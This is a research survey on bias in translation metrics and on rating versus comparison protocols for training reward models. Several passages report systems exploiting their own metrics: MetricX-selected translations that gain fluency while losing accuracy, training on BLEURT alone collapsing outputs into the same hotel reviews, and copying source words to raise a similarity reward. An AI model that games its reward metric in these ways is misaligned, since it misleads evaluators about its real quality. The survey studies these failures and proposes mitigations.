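Automatic scores can't show whether COMET or BLEU scored the translations in the table more accurately, since BLEU also penalises good paraphrases. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) therefore had people evaluate the outputs. Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 candidate translations per sentence, and raters marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

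Selecting with a single metric did not generally produce better translations than greedy decoding, and for Chinese–English, selecting with MetricX made them significantly worse. Yet in the automatic tests, selecting with MetricX raised the average scores across all languages on two other neural metrics, from 82.3 to 85.5 on XCOMET-XXL and from 76.8 to 79.0 on CometKiwi23-XXL. So evaluating with another neural metric would not have revealed the problem.

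The selected translations often read well but were less accurate. For Chinese–English user reviews, selecting with MetricX reduced the average MQM penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one review, a seller explains that an order has not shipped yet, but MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock.

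Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this was mainly because those translations were more fluent, and that modern language models are already so fluent that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in fluency.

The bias also affected WMT's 2024 campaign. Tower-v2, which used COMET for MBR decoding, ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not in human evaluation.

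### Combining metrics and holding some back

Combining metrics with different weaknesses has the best support from human evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates by each of several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer or less severe errors in these translations than in greedy ones. In the shipping example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, so it was not picked when the metrics were combined.

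Combining metrics also stopped the hotel reviews. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT together with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words, the entropy of the test outputs was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every translation was different. With BLEURT alone, it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Adding the ordinary word-by-word training objective also worked.

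A combination of metrics helps only if at least one of them detects the fault. xCOMET and MetricX both gave good scores to the Korean translation and the English paraphrase, so averaging them would not have replaced WALAR's language check. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) combines CometKiwi with LaBSE, a model that compares meaning across languages, to penalise fluent but unfaithful translations. The two scores correlate at only 0.528, so they contain different information. But LaBSE would probably score a copy of the source highly, because the copy has the same meaning as the source. *Translation with Thought* (2026) combines COMET with BLEU, after finding that a system wrote vague paraphrases and copied source words to raise its semantic similarity score. Adding BLEU reduces the reward for copying but requires reference translations.

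Researchers can also keep some metrics out of training and use them only for evaluation. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), CometKiwi only selects translations, and five other metrics evaluate them, along with people using ESA for English–Japanese. Including people is wise, because held-out metrics may share the selecting metric's biases. For pairs of systems involving Tower-v2, Pombal and colleagues measured soft pairwise accuracy and found that metrics held out from decoding did no better than COMET itself:

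| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (chose the outputs) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust is meant to correct the distorted scores. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence, and then replaces Tower-v2's COMET scores with its predictions. The improvement over uncorrected COMET was tiny. A version that learned from more systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 on all pairs, but the researchers found that combination by testing many on the same data.

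### Does the human protocol behind the metric matter?

Metrics learn from human scores, so one might expect a metric trained on experts' MQM annotations to be harder to exploit than one trained on direct assessment. The closest evidence points the other way. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used several metrics to choose among 100 candidates for each sentence, translating between German and English in both directions. They then checked how often the chosen translation got a number wrong, such as "1980" instead of "1970":

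| Metric that chose the translation | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessment (2020) | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM (2021) | 16.6% |

The MQM version was more than twice as bad with numbers, although MQM annotators can mark a wrong number as a major error. The difference was less consistent for people's names, where the MQM version was clearly worse for translations into English but only slightly worse for translations into German. The two versions of COMET come from different years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human scores. The MQM version may have done worse because expert annotation is expensive, which leaves fewer examples of rare errors to train on.

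The universal translations leave open whether training a metric on MQM scores makes it more robust than training it on direct assessment scores. BLEURT, which was trained on direct assessment scores, rewarded hotel reviews, while the version of COMET that Yan and colleagues tested was trained on MQM scores and did not collapse. But COMET also takes the source as input and builds on a different pretrained network, and either difference could explain its robustness.

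No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the annotation protocol. A fair test would train the same network twice on the same translations, once with direct assessment scores and once with MQM scores, then optimise a translation system against each resulting metric and have people judge the results. Some of the data already exists, because Freitag and colleagues collected MQM scores for translations that WMT's judges had rated in 2020. But a metric trained on either kind of score would not learn to penalise Korean in place of Chinese if the annotators never saw such an output. To prevent this, annotators would also need to rate outputs from optimised systems, whichever scale they use.

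## Do people's ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers agree?

Chatbot developers mostly train on comparisons, a practice that began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a robot or game and asked which behaviour was better. People could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They reported this as an observation from running the experiments, not a measured result.

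Christiano and colleagues did test scores against comparisons, but they used a program in place of people. The program knew the true reward and either reported a clip's exact total or named the better of two clips. The simulated robots learned much better from comparisons, while in the Atari games neither kind of feedback was consistently better. They think scores did worse for the robots because the true rewards varied widely in size, which makes regression difficult. Human ratings from 1 to 7 don't have this problem, and the program made no errors, so the test can't show which judgments people give more reliably.

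### How comparisons reached language models

Three papers applied the practice to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, and justified using comparisons in one footnote that cites earlier work on evaluating dialogue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same method for InstructGPT, but had annotators rank several answers at once to collect comparisons faster. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted a task as intuitive and familiar as possible, so they had crowd workers chat with a model and pick one of two replies at each turn.

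| Paper | What annotators did | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better | 72% with each other, 77% with researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine answers, with ties allowed | 73% with each other (77% in a separate group) |
| Bai and colleagues | Chose one of two answers and the strength of the preference | 63% with researchers |

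Chance agreement is 50%, so 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.44 and 63% to a kappa of 0.26. WMT's judges had kappas in roughly this range when they ranked translations. The summary figure is higher than it would be if it included comparisons in which someone was indifferent.

Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. But Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence comparisons still improved the reward model, though they were less useful than confident ones. They also found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. Similarly, filtering the student raters did not improve Kreutzer and colleagues' translation system.

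None of the three teams seems to have trained a model on ratings for comparison. InstructGPT's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers to a prompt, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons might not be the most efficient form of feedback. Bai and colleagues note that Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA on ratings, so ratings were a workable option at the time.

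### The same answers, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot answers. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs. For 500 of the pairs, four crowd workers rated each answer and four others compared the two.

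To check whether ratings and comparisons agreed, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, where the higher-rated answer won and equal ratings made a tie. They combined the judgments of three workers per item, averaging the ratings and taking the majority vote for comparisons. They appear to have rounded the averages to whole numbers, which creates extra ties. For example, if one answer gets 5, 5 and 6 and the other gets 4, 5 and 5, both averages round to 5 and the answers tie.

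| Outcome for a pair of answers | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner under both protocols | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie under both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for the crowd workers and 58% for GPT-3.5. This is the paper's best-known result, but in about three quarters of the crowd workers' disagreements, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, which is often harmless. The two protocols produced opposite winners, a more serious disagreement, on 14.2% of all pairs for the crowd workers. When both protocols produced a winner, the winners were opposite 34% of the time for the crowd workers and 38% for GPT-3.5.

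Ties were more common in the ratings than in the comparisons, at 41% of pairs versus 31% for people and 57% versus 47% for GPT-3.5. This is partly because the comparison form told crowd workers to use "equally good/bad" sparingly, while nothing discouraged them from giving two answers the same rating. GPT-3.5's ratings often tied because it gave most answers a 5 or a 6.

GPT-3.5 could not declare a tie in the comparisons, because its prompt only allowed it to choose one answer or the other. The researchers asked about every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two choices conflicted. The model contradicted itself in this way on 47% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if it had chosen at random.

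### Does the format cause the disagreement?

Different crowd workers did the rating and the comparing, so some disagreement would have occurred even if the format made no difference. Having a second group repeat the comparisons would show how much to expect, and the paper reports something close to this. One worker's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side called the pair equal. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time, so switching protocols produced about as much disagreement as asking another person.

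The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because combining three workers' judgments on both sides should reduce random error and make the protocols agree more with each other than one worker does with a majority. The format may therefore have had some effect, but the 60% figure greatly exaggerates it. If the two sets of human labels had been unrelated, with the same shares of wins and ties, they would have disagreed on 67% of pairs.

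The pairs were also hard to judge because both answers came from the same small model. When ratings and comparisons favored different answers, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both methods favored the same answer. A single worker's rating typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, so many of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons may come from differences too small for these workers to rate reliably.

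GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, so differences between people can't explain its inconsistency, but it was a poor judge. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs, compared with the 62% expected if they were unrelated. Better judges may be more consistent, but GPT-4's ratings and comparisons still disagreed on 50% of pairs in a smaller test.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown together. These ratings implied a different preference than separate ratings did for 58% of 500 pairs. If the difference isn't mostly noise, it suggests that seeing a competing answer affects judgments more than whether the judge rates the answers or chooses between them, as in Hsee's experiments on joint and separate evaluation.

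### What annotators noticed

For 50 instructions, the researchers asked crowd workers to explain their judgments in a line or two. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither of the two answers had a blank. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges. The second told a rambling story about two people sharing an orange and gave away the answer at the end.

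Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the story. One said that the story managed to make a riddle out of the task, while the other answer was boring. The workers who rated the answers separately gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. They had checked each answer against the instructions, and the story broke more of them. The ratings are too far apart to explain the reversal as a close call. It also suggests that when both answers break instructions, people comparing them may choose the more entertaining one over the one that breaks fewer.

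In another case, the reversal may mean little, since both answers were acceptable and their ratings averaged 6 and 6.7. The raters mostly explained why each answer met the requirements, while the people comparing the answers looked for small differences, such as whether one question sounded unnatural.

These explanations make it plausible that people look for different things when rating answers than when comparing them, but they don't establish a consistent difference. According to the paper's abstract, raters favour denser answers and people who compare favour accuracy, but in the orange example the people who compared chose the denser answer and the raters penalised it.

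### A protocol can choose its own winner

Next, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Evaluators judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They either compared the two answers directly or rated them separately, in which case the higher-rated answer won.

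When people compared, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. The researchers ran several variations with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The table shows which training data led, and by how many percentage points:

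| Experiment | Evaluators compared answers | Evaluators rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers, judged by people | Comparisons by 5.9 | Ratings by 0.7 |
| Different reward model (RoBERTa), judged by GPT-3.5 | Comparisons by 3.4 | Ratings by 5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to preferences before training | Comparisons by 2.3 | Ratings by 4.0 |
| Alpaca retrained on the selected answers, judged by GPT-3.5 | Comparisons by 1.3 | Ratings by 1.0 |

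In every row, the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback as the evaluation did better. Both reward models in the third row used the same preference loss, so the loss function can't explain the pattern. Random disagreement can't easily explain it either, since noise would not favor the model whose training feedback matched the evaluation. This is better evidence than the 60% figure that ratings and comparisons measure somewhat different things.

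The evidence is still limited. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to about two points, so leads of around one point could easily be due to chance, and people who rated the answers found almost no difference. The clearest reversals appear when GPT-3.5 is the judge. GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so a reward model could have learned its habits under each protocol.

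Even so, the experiment shows a gap in a common argument for comparisons. If a developer trains a model on comparisons and people then prefer its answers when comparing them, that doesn't show comparisons were the right choice, because a developer who trained and evaluated with ratings might find that ratings worked better. A similar problem arose when the translation metrics gave their highest scores to translations chosen using those same metrics. The problem is also common in practice. Models trained on comparisons are tested with comparisons on Arena, a popular public service described in Lambert's *Preference Data*, where users vote between two chatbot answers.

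This objection only partly applies to the early OpenAI results, because Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons but also had people rate summaries from 1 to 7. Their larger trained model received the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the model before this training and 23% for summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Training on comparisons therefore improved the ratings too. But the study didn't train a model on ratings, so nobody can tell which kind of feedback would have improved the summaries more.

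A fairer test would train separate models on ratings and rankings, then evaluate every model with both. If the results conflict, researchers would need to settle the question with a measure that uses neither, such as whether code runs correctly or whether readers can complete a task using the answer.

### Newer studies and public data

Some recent studies collect both ratings and rankings, though not all of them ask the same people the same question. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), users chat with language models about a topic while software tracks their gaze and mouse. They see either one answer or two side by side, and in both layouts they give preferences and quality scores on a 5-point scale. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the layout separately from the effect of the question. However, each topic gets only one layout, so the study doesn't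 test whether a user would judge the same answer differently in the other layout.

In its single-answer layout, users say whether they prefer the current answer or the previous one, which is unusual because the two respond to different questions. If people can make these comparisons reliably, the results could help determine the constant that ordinary preference data leaves unknown for each prompt.

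*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) also uses ratings and pairwise preferences. In an additional test with AI judges, ratings of the machine's replies fell relative to those of the human replies as conversations went on, but pairwise preferences showed no significant trend. These results need not conflict, because the judges preferred the human replies throughout, and the gap in ratings could widen without changing which reply they preferred.

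Little public human data exists for studying such questions. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Smaller and older public collections include Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons of summaries, released with the ratings from their evaluations, and Bansal and colleagues' data, which includes 4,000 human ratings and 2,000 human comparisons.

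Cost is one obstacle to collecting human feedback. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and buyers often throw out much of the early data while they refine the instructions. Default contract terms also often forbid publishing the results, so many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead.

Some "preference data" contains no direct comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model to score each answer separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, then converts the scores into preferred and rejected answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer. In that form, converted ratings look the same as direct comparisons, even though the two protocols might have picked different winners.

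## Should a reward model be trained on ratings, on preferences, or on both?

A developer training a reward model has to decide what to ask people and which loss to use on their answers. Developers usually use regression for ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences, but the two decisions are separate because they can use either loss with ratings.

Converting one kind of judgment into the other works in only one direction:

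| Judgment | Which answer is better | Size of the gap | Level of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference | Yes | No | No |
| Graded preference ("much better") | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Rating | Yes, unless tied | Yes | Yes |

As the example of Ana and Ben showed, no number of preferences reveals the level of quality. Plain preferences also don't record how much better one output is than another, which can matter even when the level doesn't. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no algorithm using only plain comparisons can reliably find the language model that people would like best. Suppose one model corrects a serious factual error on one prompt, while another has slightly nicer wording on a different prompt. Each wins one comparison and loses one. If users would pay two dollars for the correction and five cents for the wording, the first model is better, but the comparisons can't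 show it. The paper adds 25,000 judgments of people's willingness to pay and reports better results than training on comparisons alone. Graded preferences could supply some of the same information, provided that "much better" means about the same thing on every prompt.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses on nearly the same data. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not declare a tie but could say neither answer was valid.

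The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues had found far less consistency. In about a third of the pairs where ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners were different. But in their study, different people did the rating and the comparing, and the raters saw one answer at a time. Here, annotators saw both answers throughout, so the high correlation doesn't show that isolated ratings would match preferences. The preferences also added some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

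The researchers cleaned the preferences heavily. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgments, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.49 to 0.88, though much of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreements. The cleaning did help, since putting the disputed pairs back lowered the RewardBench score of one of their best reward models from 93.7 to 92.7. Kreutzer and colleagues gained nothing from filtering, but they removed unreliable judges, which also left fewer judgments to average.

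### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that use the strength. Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let $\Delta=r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)$ be the reward model's gap between the preferred and the rejected answer:

$$L_{\text{regular}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

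The margin loss is the kind Llama 2 used. The scaled loss, which is new in this paper, has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the training data.

| Reward gap | People's preference | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right order) | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong order) | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

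The margin loss can be as high when the model orders two answers correctly but by too small a gap as when it orders them wrongly. The scaled loss is highest for serious mistakes.

### Regression against Bradley-Terry

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
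| Preferences, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression, then preferences with the regular loss | 92.7 |
| Regression, then preferences with the margin loss | 93.0 |
| Regression, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss is too small to show which is better. Removing 42 training prompts that shared some wording with RewardBench, less than 1% of the data, lowered the score by more than that, from 93.7 to 93.3. The researchers had also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. The regular loss scored 1.5 points below regression overall. It did worse on safety and hard chat questions but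 better on mathematics and code (97.9 against 95.8).

Training on both kinds of data worked best, with ratings first and preferences second. When the researchers repeated the second stage with pairs made from the ratings instead of annotators' preferences, the score was 92.9, no better than that of the regression model they started from. So the gain came from information in the direct comparisons, not from the preference loss alone. Reversing the order of the stages gave only 92.2, probably because training on preferences first produced scores as low as −35, which regression then had to squeeze into the range from 0 to 4.

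The researchers reached 94.1 on RewardBench by extrapolating beyond the combined model, along the path from the regression model. This was the best score among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, but it is now mainly of historical interest because RewardBench 2 succeeded the benchmark in 2025. Even in 2024, RewardBench partly measured agreement with one AI judge, GPT-4. On the hard chat questions, a rival model beat the combined model by 11 to 19 points on the subsets where GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, but by at most 2.2 points where people had decided.

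The two kinds of reward model also differ in what their scores mean. Regression scores mostly stay on the annotators' scale, where 4 is "perfectly helpful". By contrast, the best model's scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or rejected answer in its pair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data with a fixed threshold, and preference models for reinforcement learning.

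### After training

The researchers then used their best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They tested the trained models on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The original model scored 55.7, the one trained with PPO scored 58.6, and the one trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0.

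Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each algorithm determines whether a reward is higher than expected. Their version of REINFORCE samples four answers to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the other three. PPO uses a separate network to predict the expected reward. The subtraction in REINFORCE also helps when the reward model was trained on preferences, because it removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. PPO's network has to learn those constants.

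The study did not train a language model on the regression reward and the Bradley-Terry reward under the same conditions. Its closest test used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The researchers ran it once with the preferences that annotators gave and once with pairs made from their ratings. An AI judge evaluated both models:

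| Benchmark | What the AI judge does | Collected preferences | Pairs made from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Compares two answers | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Compares two answers | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT Bench | Scores an answer from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

Collected preferences did clearly better when the judge compared answers, but the two were almost equal when it scored them. Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that reward models did best when evaluators used the protocol that had produced the training data. But the near-tie is weak evidence because it comes from MT Bench, which has only 80 two-part questions and which the researchers also used to choose which version of each model to test. On Arena Hard, both DPO models scored below the original model.

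### ReMedy: preferences made from human ratings

Pairs made from ratings brought no improvement in the HelpSteer2 experiment, but Tan and Monz trained ReMedy entirely on such pairs. Two translations of the same sentence form a pair if their direct assessment ratings are at least 25 points apart, or if their MQM scores differ by at least 0.1, the penalty for one minor punctuation error. ReMedy uses the margin loss, with a margin that grows with the gap between the ratings.

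Tan and Monz trained a small version of ReMedy, which beat COMET-22 on the same pretrained network, and a larger one with 9 billion parameters. The larger version ordered 91.2% of system pairs correctly in the 2022 data, compared with 85.0% for MetricX-XXL, a regression metric with 13 billion parameters. On segments they were practically equal (58.9% and 58.8%). The two metrics start from different pretrained networks, so the loss may not explain the gap. On the 2024 ESA scores, ReMedy did worse than a newer MetricX at both the system and segment levels. Tan and Monz attribute this mainly to Hindi and Icelandic, which the underlying language model may have seen too little of.

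The next table shows what each addition to the Bradley-Terry loss did for a version with 2 billion parameters:

| Training | System pairs | Segment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss only | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| With a penalty for scores outside −3 to 3 | 90.9% | 54.9% |
| With the penalty and a margin | 89.8% | 55.2% |
| With the penalty, a margin and calibration | 90.5% | 55.9% |

The margin made little difference, as in the HelpSteer2 experiment. The penalty mattered much more, and without it the average score rose to 17. Tan and Monz explain that the model lowers its loss by raising all its scores, but this can't be the full explanation, since adding the same amount to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Widening the gap between the scores does lower the loss, and without the penalty nothing keeps the overall level from drifting as the gaps grow. A few sentences with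 very large gaps could then dominate a system's average score, which would explain why the penalty helped most at the system level.

The calibration step uses this formula, where $r$ is the raw score:

$$s=\sigma(r/\tau)$$

Tan and Monz choose $\tau$ by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and finding the value that spreads the scores most evenly across them. For one set of mostly good English–German translations, they got $\tau=1.8$. Raw scores of 4.09 and 5.00 then become 0.907 and 0.941, instead of 0.984 and 0.993 with $\tau=1$. The conversion never changes which of two translations scores higher, so the small improvement in the table probably comes from system averages, where extreme scores now count for less, and from the threshold below which the evaluation treats a gap as a tie.

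Tan and Monz also used ReMedy to score three translations of each training sentence: the reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B, the system they were training. When they used ReMedy instead of XCOMET for this scoring, ALMA's BLEU score on the 2022 test set rose from 28.6 to 29.8, and even its XCOMET score rose slightly, from 90.2 to 90.3. This kind of training requires only identifying the best translation of each sentence, so it doesn't expose a preference model's main weakness.

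### Why differences can beat scores, and why they can lose

ReMedy discards the level of every rating and still does better than regression on the same network. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed when that can happen. They assume that every answer already has a numerical score, and compare regression on the scores with regression on the differences between them:

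$$L_{\text{score}}=\sum_{j}\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_j)-s_j\bigr)^2$$

$$L_{\text{difference}}=\sum_{j<k}\bigl[\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_j)-r_\theta(x,y_k)\bigr)-(s_j-s_k)\bigr]^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of answer $y_j$, all the answers respond to the same prompt $x$, and each loss is averaged over prompts. Lee and colleagues treat the true reward as $f(x,y)+b(x)$. The reward model can learn $f$, while $b$ is a disturbance that shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

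For an invented example, take a very simple reward model that sees only the length of an answer:

| Prompt | Length in words | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80 |
| Easy | 200 | 90 |
| Hard | 400 | 30 |
| Hard | 500 | 40 |

On both prompts, another 100 words of explanation raises the rating by 10 points. But the line that best fits all four ratings falls by 14 points per 100 words, because the hard prompt has longer answers and lower ratings. A model fitted to the ratings would therefore pick the worse answer to both prompts. A model fitted to the differences within each prompt, 90 − 80 and 40 − 30, learns the correct 10 points, because whatever lowered the ratings on the hard prompt cancels out.

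Regression on the ratings does better when there is no disturbance and the answers to each prompt are nearly the same length. For example, the answers might have 100 and 110 words for one prompt and 500 and 510 for the other, with all ratings following a single line apart from random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Regression on the ratings uses the large contrast in length between prompts, so its estimate of the effect of 100 words has a standard error of about 1.25 points. Regression on the differences has only two contrasts of ten words each, so its standard error is 50 points, which makes the estimate useless when the true effect is 10.

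Lee and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds for linear models in general, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Taking differences removes the error due to the disturbance, but it can increase the error due to noise when answers to the same prompt have similar features, so neither loss is always better. In their simulations, regression on scores was better without a disturbance, but regression on differences became better as the disturbance grew.

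They also tested both losses on real language model answers. A small Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models scored them. They then trained linear models to predict these scores from the Llama model's internal representation of each answer. Regression on differences was significantly better for all three sets of scores once there were at least 64 scored answers per prompt. With 512 scored answers per prompt, the gap between the reward of the answers it picked and the best available reward was 10% to 24% smaller than with regression on scores.

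People rarely rate 64 answers to one prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two per prompt. The clear advantage of differences therefore applies mostly to scores that a program can easily produce. The linear models were also far less flexible than a reward model made by training a whole language model. A large model can learn from the prompt that hard questions get lower ratings, which leaves less variation between prompts for differences to remove. This may be why regression was competitive in the HelpSteer2 experiment.

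### When people compare better than they score

Lee and colleagues start from existing scores, so their analysis doesn't cover what to ask people. Subtracting one answer's rating from another's gives a difference, but a person who compares the two answers directly might make fewer mistakes.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied that question. They begin with a tempting argument for ratings. Anyone can turn ratings into comparisons, and processing data can't add information to it, so ratings must be at least as informative. The argument fails if people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. To test this, the researchers gave seven tasks to crowd workers, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to score or to compare. A longer version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015),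 gives these error rates:

| Task | Direct comparisons | Scores turned into comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% |
| Quality of advertising tag-lines | 44% | 42% |

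Search results and tag-lines have no right answer, so their figures show how often workers disagreed. Workers who compared items took 27% to 56% less time, depending on the task. They were also more accurate at judging sights and sounds, but hardly more accurate on the two tasks that involve reading text. Comparisons did slightly worse for tag-lines, the task closest to rating chatbot answers. Small gaps in this table deserve little weight, because the 2014 version of the paper has different figures for several tasks. For scored distances, for example, it has 46% where this version has 20%.

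Shah and colleagues also worked out how much error remains after combining many judgments. If $n$ ratings are spread evenly over $d$ items, and each has random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the average squared error in the estimated qualities is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, the error is $\sigma_o^2\,d/n$ multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so the choice between protocols depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, not on the budget. The theory bounds the extra factor only very loosely. Under the 2014 bounds, comparisons are provably better only if ratings are about nine times as noisy, and ratings are provably better only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy. Most real tasks fall between these two thresholds.

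A rough calculation gives a more usable threshold for two answers of similar quality. If different judges rate the two answers, the difference between their ratings has an error variance of $2\sigma_c^2$. If one judge compares the answers directly, Thurstone's formula gives an error variance of $2\sigma_c^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the judge's two impressions. But the judge only says which answer is better, which preserves about 64% of the information in a numerical difference. One comparison therefore tells us more about the gap between the answers than two ratings if $1-\rho$ is below 0.64, or $\rho$ is above about 0.36. If a comparison takes no longer than a single rating, comparing gives more information about the gap in the same time even when the errors are independent. The calculation leaves out what ratings also measure, which is how good each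 answer is on the rating scale.

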